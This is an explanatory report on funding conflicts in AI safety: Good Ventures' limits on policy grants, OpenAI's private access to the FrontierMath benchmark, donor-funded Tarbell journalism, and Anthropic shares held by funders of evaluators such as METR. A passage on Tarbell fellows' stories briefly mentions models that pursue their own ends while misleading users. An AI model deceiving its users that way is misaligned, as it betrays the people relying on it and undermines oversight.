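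Habryka went further and blamed Open Philanthropy for the lack of alternatives. He said that its staff had discouraged him for years from working on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and on Lightspeed Grants, a later project meant to attract donors besides Tallinn. He recalled that after six months of delay, they told him they would not fund anything at Lightcone except LessWrong. His account gives only one side of these private conversations. He accepted that it was reasonable to leave Tallinn to pay for some of this work. Moskovitz said he was sorry if it had happened, and took "a good deal of responsibility" for the time the field had lost. Others in the thread blamed the movement more widely, because its leading figures had relied on two large funders and discouraged people from taking well-paid jobs so that they could donate.

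Good Ventures met its obligations to existing grantees fairly well. It told them before the public announcement, and at least some received the rest of their grants or a final payment. It did much worse by people who had no grant yet and by donors who might have replaced it. Both groups needed to know which fields it was leaving, when the money would stop, and whether it had lost faith in the work or only wanted someone else to take responsibility for it. Moskovitz was entitled to refuse to debate each decision, but the foundation could have published a list of fields without answering comments on it.

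## Disputes over whether funders limit what AI safety groups say

In June 2024 Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had made some people more cautious about the subjects they took on. By the end of that year critics were alleging more specifically that Good Ventures would not fund conservative work on AI policy, that its grantees were lenient towards AI companies, and that anyone who criticised the donors risked losing funding. Much of the argument took place online between Habryka, whose organisation had lost its funding, and Luke Muehlhauser, who posts as lukeprog and whose team at Open Philanthropy handled AI governance and policy.

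### Conservative policy work

Habryka made the broadest version of the first claim in 2024, when he concluded from various things he had heard that Open Philanthropy did not want to fund any policy work that was "even slightly right of center". He blamed Moskovitz's ties to the Democratic Party, and put Moskovitz's personal donations to Joe Biden's 2020 campaign at $24 million. He feared that a neutral policy group might stop talking to Republicans to protect its grant, and that AI safety would become a partisan issue as a result. Another critic, otherwise less hostile to Open Philanthropy, thought that even many of the groups it funded as bipartisan leaned left, and suggested asking such groups what share of their staff were Republicans.

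Muehlhauser's post in late 2024 seemed to contradict both of them. He wrote that nearly all the American policy work Open Philanthropy funded was nonpartisan or bipartisan. Most people in the field were personally left of centre, so he considered work that reached conservatives especially urgent, and his team regularly recommended right-of-centre projects to "several funders". He did not say whether Good Ventures was one of them.

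When a reader asked about this, Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy "some time ago" that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He called the boundaries "somewhat fuzzy", thought they might shift, and said they were very different from Habryka's description. Another reader asked which kinds of advocacy he meant, but he does not seem to have answered.

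The first reader had not criticised Good Ventures for declining work that conflicted with its donors' values, but wanted people to know about this limit. Someone who cared about conservative AI policy might then decide to earn money and donate it rather than do the work themselves.

Muehlhauser didn't think the limit should change many people's plans. Other donors had millions, perhaps tens of millions, of dollars available for this work, and his team had searched for years and found only a few projects it thought good enough. He encouraged anyone who wanted to start a group on the right to apply.

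Habryka doubted that money was so easy to find. He thought Muehlhauser never met most of the people who could do good work on the political right, partly because of the funders' earlier choices. He knew of one or two conservative projects that had found funding, and he had the impression that Open Philanthropy had been slightly unhelpful to them. Muehlhauser guessed that his staff had thought those projects weak even after counting their politics in their favour. Neither man named the projects, so outsiders can't judge who was right.

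Muehlhauser also wrote that the other donors turned down most of what Open Philanthropy recommended. This is compatible with his claim that good projects usually found money. If five donors each have a 20 percent chance of saying yes and decide independently, a project has about a 67 percent chance of getting at least one yes. But donors who share an adviser and have similar tastes don't decide independently, and making a case to five donors takes longer than making it to one.

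Habryka tried to test his claim by giving a chatbot a spreadsheet of 151 grants that Open Philanthropy had recommended in 2024. The chatbot found no right-of-centre US policy groups among the recipients, and it classed 11 grants, worth about 4 percent of the money, as left of centre. This is weak evidence. The 11 included grants to two groups that campaign for more housebuilding, which has supporters in both parties, and one to a trade association for plant-based foods. Habryka himself had a low opinion of the chatbot's answer.

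Some evidence also contradicts the broad version of his claim. Open Philanthropy had funded AI policy advocacy by Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right. Good Ventures also paid for work that involved Republicans, including Horizon's fellows, and Muehlhauser expected its grantees to do more such work once Republicans controlled both Congress and the White House.

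Good Ventures avoided funding some advocacy from the right, but it did not stop its grantees from talking to conservatives. The limit affected who received its money more than what recipients could say. Habryka thought most readers of the original post would have concluded that Good Ventures had no such limit, and he was probably right. Muehlhauser answered when asked, but he was asked only because a reader already suspected the answer. Founders then had little guidance beyond the word "fuzzy" until October 2025, when Good Ventures agreed to consider a wider range of this work.

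### Criticism of AI companies

The claim that grantees avoid criticising AI companies rests mostly on anecdotes. One writer accused Open Philanthropy of being reluctant to fund anyone who tried to stop the companies, citing friendships between senior people at Open Philanthropy and Anthropic, and Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic. Until about a year earlier, the writer had considered Open Philanthropy the gold standard for careful analysis. Another person had heard "a few people" complain that Open Philanthropy made it harder to advocate AI safety policies in public because it feared the effect on Anthropic, but gave no specific cases and asked other readers for some.

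The critic who had asked about Republican staff reported seeing Open Philanthropy try to block or restrain several attempts to explain the dangers of AI plainly to policymakers. The critic expected Open Philanthropy to reply that the people involved were too inexperienced and might do harm. The critic thought the blocking had become less severe over time, but also described a culture in which people felt they had to check with others before speaking, and it was much easier to criticise someone for acting than for doing nothing.

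For example, the critic suspected that the Center for AI Safety would never have organised its 2023 public statement on the risk of extinction from AI if its director had belonged to Open Philanthropy's circle. But the centre was receiving millions of dollars from Good Ventures around the time it published the statement. The critic could answer that the director took the money but was not socially close to the people who recommended it. In that case the pressure would come from friends and colleagues rather than from grants, and changing donors would not remove it.

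Habryka's view of this allegation was fairly mild. He thought that after the fight over Altman's dismissal in 2023, people could criticise OpenAI without upsetting Open Philanthropy. He considered criticism of Anthropic "slightly risky", mainly for people who called the company harmful or said it should stop, and thought people who mixed criticism with praise had little to fear. He thought Open Philanthropy had once been much worse about this. Habryka seldom gave Open Philanthropy the benefit of the doubt, so the fact that he called the risk slight is a good reason to distrust stronger versions of the claim. He gave no examples either.

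Muehlhauser replied that the leading AI companies were creating enormous risks with inadequate precautions, and that people should criticise specific reckless behaviour. He said several grantees regularly did so in their official communications, as did many of their senior employees, but added that "this happens too infrequently". He also said that groups his organisation had supported often proposed policies that nearly all the leading companies seemed to oppose. Grantees could reasonably take this as permission from the person who led the work on AI policy, but Good Ventures could still refuse a grant he recommended.

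Some readers doubted that grantees criticised companies as often as Muehlhauser said, so he posted a list of 32 examples that a colleague had collected, most of them links to posts on X. Six were by Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI. One was a critique of Anthropic's research into how its models work internally. The list also included a Future of Life Institute index that graded companies on safety, with several grantees among the graders, and an open letter that asked AI companies to let employees raise concerns publicly.

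Habryka found mistakes in the list. Two links went to posts by journalists at Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox, and Muehlhauser agreed that Open Philanthropy had never funded it. Habryka also questioned an entry for a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, which had for a time avoided Open Philanthropy's money because of conflicts of interest. The entry was fair because Open Philanthropy had funded the centre in 2022.

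Two wrong entries out of 32 make little difference to the argument. How the colleague chose the examples matters more. Muehlhauser called the list a "convenience sample", meaning it contained whatever was easy to find, and it covered Open Philanthropy's own staff as well as grantees. The list is enough to refute the idea that grantees never dare to criticise AI companies, but not to establish how often they hold back. It consists largely of personal posts, although Muehlhauser had also spoken of official communications. He did not say how many of the examples were about Anthropic.

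A better test would compare how often groups funded by Good Ventures criticise Anthropic with how often similar groups without that funding do. Researchers would need to choose the second set of groups carefully, because Tallinn, the most obvious alternative funder, has also invested in Anthropic.

### Criticism of the donors

Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it about fundamental premises, including whether AI could cause a global catastrophe. Habryka accepted that Open Philanthropy was happy to work with its critics, but his "honest best guess" was that this was "much less true" of Good Ventures. He thought public criticism of Moskovitz could affect whether a grant went through after Open Philanthropy recommended it.

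This was conjecture, as Habryka said, and he named no grantee that had lost money for criticising the donors. Muehlhauser replied to some of Habryka's points but not this one. Muehlhauser's hundreds of examples of disagreement with a funder about AI don't settle the matter, because such disagreement is different from attacking the funder.

Lightcone is a poor test of the theory, even though its leader, Habryka, criticised the donors and it lost their support. Moskovitz had attributed the decision to Lightcone's association with the rationality community, and the criticism in these discussions came afterwards. When Habryka raised the damage to open debate in 2024, Moskovitz replied that, as far as he knew, nobody at Open Philanthropy had lost a job over the disagreement, and that many of its staff agreed with Habryka and wanted to keep working with him. This suggests that employees could safely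 disagree with the donor, but it is weak evidence about grantees.

More broadly, Habryka wrote that Open Philanthropy would never directly ask people to avoid controversy. Instead, people who said strange things, or who might become politically opposed to it, would "just get less and less funding" until they took the hint. This is hard to disprove, because the lack of any instruction is consistent with both indirect pressure and no pressure.

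Some of Habryka's guesses about particular groups can be checked. He thought Redwood Research probably could no longer get Open Philanthropy's support, though he was quite uncertain. He also had the impression that Open Philanthropy had pushed FAR.AI away from research it considered important and towards recruiting people into the field. Open Philanthropy later recommended its large grant for FAR.AI's technical research, and Coefficient Giving did the same for Redwood. Gleave's six posts criticising AI companies evidently did not prevent the grant to FAR.AI. Habryka could still have been right about 2024, since budgets had grown and priorities may have changed by the time of the grants. The grants also don't show what happens to a group that attacks Good Ventures itself.

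Habryka also claimed that Good Ventures supplied at least 95 percent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, and he expected that share to continue. Muehlhauser said the figure was wrong, including for his own team, and pointed to a counterexample, apparently the fund against lead poisoning.

Habryka estimated that donors other than Good Ventures were putting about $20 million a year into that fund. He credited Open Philanthropy with half of this, or $10 million a year, because he thought others had also helped to bring the money in. Good Ventures gave about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, so other donors would have to give about $32 million a year to supply 5 percent of the total. Open Philanthropy would need roughly three projects of this size every year to reach that share, and Habryka didn't think they existed.

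The weak point is the assumption that there was little other money to count. Muehlhauser had written that in the previous year alone, Open Philanthropy had helped move "tens of millions" of dollars from other donors to groups working on global catastrophic risks. The table uses $30 million as one possible reading of that phrase.

| Money counted from other donors | Amount a year | Good Ventures' share |
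|---|---|---|
| The one fund, with half the credit | $10 million | 98 percent |
| The one fund, with full credit | $20 million | 97 percent |
| The fund and $30 million more, with half the credit | $25 million | 96 percent |
| The fund and $30 million more, with full credit | $50 million | 92 percent |

The two men counted differently, so both could be right. Habryka wanted to include only money that donors would not have given without Open Philanthropy's advice, an amount no grant list can show. He offered to bet that, counted this way, Good Ventures' share for 2024 was above 90 percent. Muehlhauser did not want to spend more time on the argument and never gave his own figure.

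A grantee looking for a replacement funder cares more about whether the money arrives than about who deserves credit for it. By that standard, the 95 percent figure was soon out of date. Other donors supplied about a fifth of the money in 2025, according to Berger's figures, and their share would still be about 11 percent if they were given only half the credit for it. But these figures cover all causes, and a group that had offended Good Ventures would need to know how much of the other donors' money was available to groups like it.

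### OpenAI's contract with Epoch AI

None of these allegations is about a written condition, such as a funder's right to review reports before publication or a ban on disparaging the funder. Such a ban would directly support the critics' claim, but a confidentiality clause would be harder to interpret because it might protect the grantee's plans as much as the funder's reputation.

One dispute from the same period involved a contract, whose main terms are public, between the research group Epoch AI and the AI company OpenAI. In November 2024, Epoch announced FrontierMath, a test of AI systems' mathematical ability. Mathematicians had written hundreds of new problems for it and kept them unpublished so that a model could not have seen the answers during training. The best earlier score was 2 percent. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored 25.2 percent. Epoch did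 not publicly acknowledge until then that OpenAI had supported the test.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Under the contract, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement but received it only ahead of the o3 announcement. It then added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI, but did not explain what the company could see. AI News' *Epoch AI Faces Criticism Over OpenAI Funding Transparency for FrontierMath* reports that Epoch explained this in January 2025, after a contractor known as Meemi had complained on LessWrong.

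More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports Meemi's claim that they did not know about OpenAI's role even after the o3 announcement. They had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and Epoch had told them not to email the problems or use common online editing tools. According to Meemi, most of them believed that only Epoch would use their work. Some may have thought they were helping to build a warning system for dangerous abilities, and would have objected to giving a developer a better way to measure its progress.

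Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said the contract had "specifically prevented" Epoch from disclosing who paid and what access OpenAI had. He thought Epoch should have negotiated harder. In its official account, however, Epoch acknowledged that the contract had never stopped it from telling the contributing mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor. It had told some of them, without naming OpenAI, but had not done so systematically. The mathematicians therefore did not know the company's name because of OpenAI's terms, but many did not know that any AI company was involved because Epoch had communicated poorly.

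OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except for 50 problems for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the material with anyone else, so OpenAI could study a test that its competitors could not see.

Besiroglu wrote as if the set of 50 reserved problems already existed and allowed Epoch to check results independently. At about the same time, Epoch's lead mathematician said that the team was still developing the set and had not yet verified OpenAI's score, though he personally believed the score was genuine.

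Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Readers urged him to get this in writing. One contributing mathematician replied that a written promise would not be very reassuring either, since outsiders would struggle to check whether OpenAI had kept it. Another participant pointed out that a written promise would at least increase OpenAI's legal risk if a whistleblower revealed a breach.

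OpenAI could also have benefited without training on the problems. A company that can run a test whenever it likes can try it on many small experimental models and keep the changes that raise the score. If Epoch held the test and graded only finished models, OpenAI would learn much less from each result. One participant understood this worry but still thought FrontierMath was worth having, because the benefit of informing the public about AI progress would outweigh the effect of speeding up OpenAI's work.

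Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*, reported that OpenAI had not yet answered a question about whether it had used its access in training o3. The title quotes Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of the industry, on how OpenAI had presented the model. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke its promise. But people who read about the 25 percent score in December could not have known that the company had the answers to most of the questions, and they would have wanted to know that before judging the result.

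Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to data before they took part, and to publish the same information. It has largely kept the promise to publish. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* names OpenAI as a supporter, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* also discloses the company's exclusive access to part of the test and refers readers to a statement on conflicts of interest. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and others, and commits Epoch to disclosing all research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. When choosing partners, Epoch considers, among other things, whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes.

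The page gives the amounts of nearly all the large donations but of none of the work that companies commissioned. One reader used Epoch's job advertisements to estimate that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million. Coefficient Giving and its predecessor account for about $47.8 million on the page, or roughly 96 percent of the donations with published amounts. If the estimate is about right, OpenAI was a minor source of income for Epoch, but it still got a say in when Epoch could name it.

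In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42 percent of the problems. OpenAI is listed on the funding page for an audit of the test's data that year. Keeping the problems secret had protected them from use in training, but it also meant that outside mathematicians, who might have noticed the errors sooner, couldn't see them.

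## Donor-funded journalism about AI

Some of the donors in these disputes also pay the salaries of reporters who might cover them, through the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that launched in 2022. Tarbell trains journalists to report on AI and pays them while they work in other organisations' newsrooms. It also gives grants for individual stories and runs its own publication, Transformer. In October 2026 it began to fund whole reporting teams.

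Nearly all of Tarbell's money comes from a few donors. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in the Trace database, puts Tarbell's income since 2022 at about $26 million. Coefficient Giving gave $23.1 million of that, or 89 percent, and Jaan Tallinn gave $2.1 million. The EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund of the Long-Term Future Fund, gave about $593,000, and the Future of Life Institute gave $150,000. Seven smaller donors gave the remaining $39,000 or so.

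### How fellows reach a newsroom

Tarbell's main programme is a one-year fellowship. According to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*, fellows take a three-month remote course, meet for a week in person and then work as reporters in a newsroom for nine months, sometimes followed by a further year. They earn between $75,000 and $120,000. Senior fellows, who need at least seven years' experience, earn up to $135,000. Past hosts include Time, CBS News, MIT Technology Review, Bloomberg, the Guardian and The Verge. The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025.

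Applicants do a work test and an interview with Tarbell before they meet the newsrooms. Editors therefore choose among people Tarbell has approved, much as congressional offices choose among Horizon's fellows. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* quotes Tarbell's promise to judge applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment".

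Tarbell described the fellowship a little differently to effective altruists. A recruitment post on their forum, *applications for the 2026 tarbell fellowship are open*, sought people "thinking deeply about the implications of transformative artificial intelligence". It gave several reasons to choose journalism, including that reporters can "drive engagement with specific policy proposals" and hold AI companies to account. Many editors would agree with the second, but the first sounds more like advocacy. Even if every applicant were judged fairly, the fellowship could lean toward the donors' view if enough applicants came from places like the forum.

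Tarbell has offered staff and freelance journalists grants of $1,000 to $20,000 for single stories. In the 2025 round, journalists could apply without an outlet, but Tarbell would pay them only once they had a letter of interest from an editor, according to GFMD's *Tarbell AI Reporting Grants*. Someone outside Tarbell therefore had to think the story was worth running.

### The $10 million for newsrooms

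In October 2026 Tarbell announced that it would give at least $10 million to news organisations by the end of 2027. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) described the centre as "close to the AI safety movement". The pledge is 25 times the roughly $400,000 that Tarbell had committed in grants over the previous four years. *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reported that most of the new grants will be between $50,000 and $500,000, though a few could be worth millions.

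The first two grants involve NPR, the American public radio network. *Machine Gods*, a video podcast that Kevin Roose and Casey Newton make in partnership with NPR, receives $480,000. NPR's Power and Influence team receives $250,000 to expand its coverage of how AI affects politics, money and power. News organisations can apply for the rest until 11 December.

Tarbell is regranting this money, so the original donors' shares can only be estimated. If Tarbell draws on each source of income in proportion to its size, about $427,000 of the money for *Machine Gods* comes from Coefficient Giving. The true figure may differ because donors can restrict their gifts to other parts of Tarbell's work.

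Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*, lists the subjects Tarbell wants to support, including accountability reporting on leading AI companies, lobbying and campaign finance, AI policy, developments in China, effects on jobs, and AI's "transformative potential". The list leaves room for favourable stories. Tarbell can still influence what newsrooms cover, because an editor with no money for a technology reporter may be able to get a grant to cover a subject on the list.

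Abu-Fadel describes one priority as the influence of AI companies and "aligned political groups" on politics and regulation. Groups that want stricter rules also spend money on politics, and some of them have the same donors as Tarbell. Investigating those groups would fit under lobbying and campaign finance, but a newsroom might reasonably wonder whether Tarbell would welcome the proposal. NPR's team will be worth watching because the donors behind its grant are an obvious subject for a desk that covers AI, money and power.

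Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, said the new fund would let the centre support a wider range of perspectives. Roose told Semafor that Newton had worked with Tarbell through his newsletter, Platformer, and that Tarbell had not interfered with editorial decisions.

### Who controls the story and who informs the reader

Crosson describes two firewalls, one between the donors and Tarbell and another between Tarbell and the newsrooms. Under the second, fellows and their hosts have full control of their work, and Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". In *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), people familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media, which owns The Verge, likewise said that fellows worked under the newsroom's own editors, though none would discuss it on the record.

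A firewall of this kind forbids the funder from instructing the newsroom, but it doesn't affect which fellows are selected or an editor's wish to have another free reporter next year. The Washington Examiner noted that NBC took on its fellow a month before announcing major layoffs. An editor in that position might hesitate to upset Tarbell, although nobody has produced an example of this happening.

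Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks its partner newsrooms to disclose its support. Each newsroom decides how to word the disclosure and whether to put it on every story, only on stories that mention a Tarbell donor, or on a page that few readers will visit.

Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* sets out more detailed rules. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder. Funders take no part in choosing stories and do not review them, and Transformer discloses the relationship whenever it reports on a funder or interviews someone who works for one. Staff may not own AI-related funds or shares in individual companies they cover. A reporter whose spouse works for an AI company may not cover that company directly.

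Transformer also states its outlook openly. It says there is a "non-negligible chance" that society is close to developing transformative AI, which could pose risks to society as a whole. It covers AI "through that lens", so readers who disagree know its assumptions. A Tarbell fellow's story in a general newspaper carries no such statement. It shouldn't need one if the newspaper's editors are in charge, but readers know less about the outlook behind the story.

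The rules have gaps that matter in a field with so few donors. Transformer has to disclose its tie to Coefficient Giving if it interviews one of the funder's employees, but not if it interviews a researcher whose whole organisation depends on the same funder. Many of the experts a reporter would naturally call work at such organisations. The rules also don't require a disclosure in a story about Anthropic, in which both Moskovitz and Tallinn have invested. Friendships are exempt, which is probably unavoidable, since any reporter who covers a small field for long will make friends in it.

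Deciding when writers should disclose past funding is even harder. Transformer requires disclosure of financial ties but does not specify whether a fellowship or grant from an earlier job counts. Mentioning an old fellowship in every article for the rest of a writer's career would be excessive. A sentence in the writer's published biography would usually be enough, with a note in the article itself when it is about the former funder.

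### OpenAI's complaint to NBC

In autumn 2025, NBC News published a story by a Tarbell fellow about OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits that had criticised the company, including the Future of Life Institute, a Tarbell donor. According to Tani, OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, rather than about the reporting, and NBC then quietly added a disclosure to the story. OpenAI declined to comment to Semafor.

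Crosson replied that it was "telling" that OpenAI was trying to discredit independent reporting instead of addressing its findings. An executive at an outlet that had worked with Tarbell thought OpenAI was "looking for a conspiracy, instead of inward".

OpenAI was right about the disclosure, because the institute was a party to the dispute in the story and was helping to fund the organisation that paid the reporter. Readers should have been told this when the story came out, and Transformer's own rules would have required it. But the omission is weak evidence against the story, because other journalists reported the same subpoenas and OpenAI's chief strategy officer publicly defended them. The institute's $150,000 is also less than 1 percent of the money on Manifund's list, though it would have been a larger share in 2025.

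Political critics argue more broadly that newsrooms are accepting free labour from people who have a viewpoint to promote. Tani thought editors "may want to think twice" about this at a time of very low trust in the media, but he also credited the fellows with real scoops, some of them critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Semafor itself had hosted a Tarbell fellow, but ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

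Coefficient Giving's communications director, Naina Bajekal, responded that the organization had no involvement in coverage decisions. Bajekal used to be executive editor of Time, which has hosted four Tarbell fellows. Tani mentioned her former job.

Some of the attacks offer much less evidence. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a piece in a partisan newsletter, claims that Tarbell's money buys coverage that treats AI "as a slow-motion apocalypse". A price per story, however it is calculated, does not show whether the reporting was accurate or fair.

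### Other subjects, other donors

Donors pay for journalism on many subjects, and the usual rules allow it. The Institute for Nonprofit News has a standard that lets a newsroom accept money to cover a particular topic, as long as the newsroom keeps editorial control and gives the donor no right to review the work. AJI, which publishes the Washington news site NOTUS, has adopted this standard. The Examination, which investigates threats to public health, follows it too, and its *Policies* also promise a firewall between revenue and news decisions. Tarbell's firewall is much the same, but a newsroom that wants a Tarbell fellow has to choose from Tarbell's candidates, whereas a health newsroom with a grant can hire any reporter it likes.

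Some newsrooms disclose more than Tarbell does. The Center for Public Integrity's *Gift Acceptance Policy* requires the newsroom to disclose the relationship whenever a story mentions one of its funders, and to list every donor of $250 or more, compared with $10,000 or more at Tarbell.

The closest precedent for the fellowship was a programme from the other side of American politics, run by the Charles Koch Institute, which combined journalism classes with a subsidised job at a partner news organisation. About 40 fellows finished the first course in March 2018. CJR, a magazine about the press, reported that the partners included the Washington Examiner, which later criticised Tarbell for an arrangement it had used itself. This makes the Examiner's surprise less convincing, but its readers might fairly have asked the same questions about the Koch fellows.

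CNN has faced a similar dispute over donor-funded reporting on nuclear weapons. The Outrider Foundation, a charity, pays for a CNN reporter on the subject and previously had a similar deal with USA Today. When the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative site, asked about the arrangement for its article *Anti-Nuke Charity Pays for CNN Reporter on Nuke Beat*, CNN pointed to its disclaimer that it keeps full editorial control. Such a disclaimer doesn't prove that the money has no effect, but it tells readers about the funding without their having to wait for an aggrieved company to complain, as they did at NBC.

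OpenAI also funds journalism, on a larger scale than Tarbell's grants. Tofel (2026), in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, calls it the leading corporate supporter of American journalism, with $25 million in cash to US newsrooms over the last few years. That is close to the total Tarbell has received since it began. Some of OpenAI's money goes through the American Journalism Project and the Lenfest Institute for Journalism. Tofel disclosed that both have been his consulting clients.

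Tofel, who used to run the business side of ProPublica, has long opposed vetting donors for their politics or business practices. He argues that a newsroom that bans some donors invites doubts about whether it can cover those it bans fairly, and seems to endorse those it accepts. This is a good reason for newsrooms not to refuse Tarbell's money just because its donors worry about AI. The argument is weaker when the donor has a direct stake in the reporter's subject, since a newsroom can accept a gift from an oil company without letting the company supply its energy correspondent.

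Funders may also need their own rules on conflicts of interest. Newsrooms' rules can't manage these conflicts alone, because the funder chooses the subjects and the candidates before any editor is involved. In November 2026 Poynter, a journalism institute, released a free guide to help funders anticipate and manage such conflicts, according to Editor and Publisher's *Poynter releases new conflict of interest guidelines for journalism funders*.

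### Looking for a slant in the stories

The Washington Examiner reviewed the articles of Tarbell's 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. It gave no counts and did not explain how it classified the articles. It also did not compare them with the work of AI reporters whom Tarbell doesn't pay, who might cover these topics just as often.

The Examiner's examples also fit its theory badly. Of the stories it listed, only those about models that pursue their own ends while misleading users are close to the main concern that led Moskovitz and Tallinn to fund AI safety. The others covered chatbots and eating disorders, deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models, and the energy that data centres use. The Examiner acknowledged that fellows had also written a handful of positive stories. One fellow, at the South China Morning Post, reported that AI had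 made a Chinese company's research more efficient.

The Examiner made a similar claim about The Argument, a centre-left publication that received $1 million from Open Philanthropy in 2025 for journalism on abundance, progress and economic growth. The Argument later ran a piece on why people need to be able to sue AI companies and a favourable review of a book about the danger of human extinction. The grant was for other subjects, so a link between the money and these pieces depends on the editors having guessed what else the donor would like, and they may have run the pieces because they found them interesting.

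Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, wrote on Manifund's site that several Tarbell journalists had interviewed him, and that they had read the papers, asked critical questions and made fewer factual errors than most reporters. He stressed that he didn't mean they shared his opinions. However, he was explaining why he had recommended a $10,000 donation to Tarbell, and he is not a neutral judge of AI safety coverage because reporters interview him on the subject.

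A fair test would compare fellows' stories with AI stories by other reporters at the same newsrooms in the same months. Readers who didn't know who wrote each story would classify its subject and tone. They would also count how many of the experts it quoted worked for groups that share funders with Tarbell, since this could reveal a bias that the tone doesn't show. Any difference might still reflect whom Tarbell selects rather than pressure on fellows. To separate the two, researchers could compare what the same people wrote before and after Tarbell began to pay them.

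## Anthropic shares and the independence of groups that evaluate AI companies

Reporters who cover AI often rely on third-party evaluators of AI models. Some donors who pay for AI safety work also bought shares in Anthropic when it was founded, and evaluators now assess Anthropic's models. As the company's value rose sharply, critics began to argue that evaluators could not financially afford to harm it.

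### Who owns the shares

Another AI safety donor, former Google head Eric Schmidt, joined Tallinn and Moskovitz in Anthropic's first funding round, according to the EA Forum. Tallinn has described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. Neither he nor Schmidt seems to have published what his stake is now worth.

More is known about Moskovitz's stake. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces a long extract from a New York Times article published on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Moskovitz had been a nonvoting board observer. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved their shares into a nonprofit so that they would not personally profit from selling them. Their spokesman, Mike Levine, declined to name the nonprofit. The newspaper said the stake would be worth billions of dollars.

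Two months earlier, Kevin Bass, a critic of Anthropic, had published on X what he called an audit of its finances. Bass (2026) identified the nonprofit as the Good Ventures Foundation and said the shares made up most of its portfolio. He valued them at $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later.

The second figure is plausible. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, and *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a $1 trillion company after its listing. A $500 million stake that grew at the same rate would be worth about $8.1 billion, or somewhat less after accounting for the new shares Anthropic issued in between.

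But the $7.7 billion is almost certainly an estimate, not a figure from a tax return. Good Ventures' financial year ends in June, and its return for the year to June 2026 was not due until November, after Bass wrote. The return for the year to June 2025 could show whether the foundation had received the shares and what they were worth then. The previous year's return covers too early a period to help. Until the couple names the nonprofit or a return lists the shares, the safest description is a stake worth several billion dollars, held by a nonprofit that may be Good Ventures.

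Anthropic's prospectus might not settle the matter either. US rules require a prospectus to name anyone who owns more than 5 percent of a class of voting shares and any shareholder selling in the offering. A $7.7 billion stake in a $1 trillion company is less than 1 percent.

A stake this small also gives the owner of Moskovitz's former shares little control over Anthropic's decisions, even though the owner has a great deal of money at stake in them. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic can elect a majority of the directors.

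### Who pays Redwood and METR

Redwood Research clearly depends on Coefficient Giving. In September 2026 it was operating on a $36 million grant from the funder, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI systems, and whether it depends on the funder is harder to judge.

METR names about twenty supporters on its website, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Britain's AI Security Institute, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the Audacious Project, which gave METR its first large institutional funding. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures are not on the list. METR also earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

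Anthropic's early investors appear among the funders METR thanks, though less directly than Bass suggested. The list includes Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Tallinn's and Moskovitz's money. It also includes Longview's pooled funds, which can contain money from almost anyone.

METR's list of funders gives no amounts and ends with "many others", so nobody outside METR can calculate what share of its budget comes from people with Anthropic shares. Other evaluators publish more. Epoch AI's *Our funding* gives the date and size of each donation of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. METR could answer much of the criticism by publishing a similar list.

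METR has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations "made by or at the direction of" employees of the leading ones. METR's *Why donate?* repeats this rule for prospective donors. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, described a looser earlier version in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, under which METR could take money from company employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. Barnes once worked at OpenAI and has sold all her shares in it to avoid a real or apparent conflict of interest.

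The tighter rule matters more now that Anthropic's listing has made many of its employees rich and several have promised to give away much of their money. The rule still has a gap, because if Anthropic employees contribute to a pooled fund and its managers choose METR, no employee has directed the gift.

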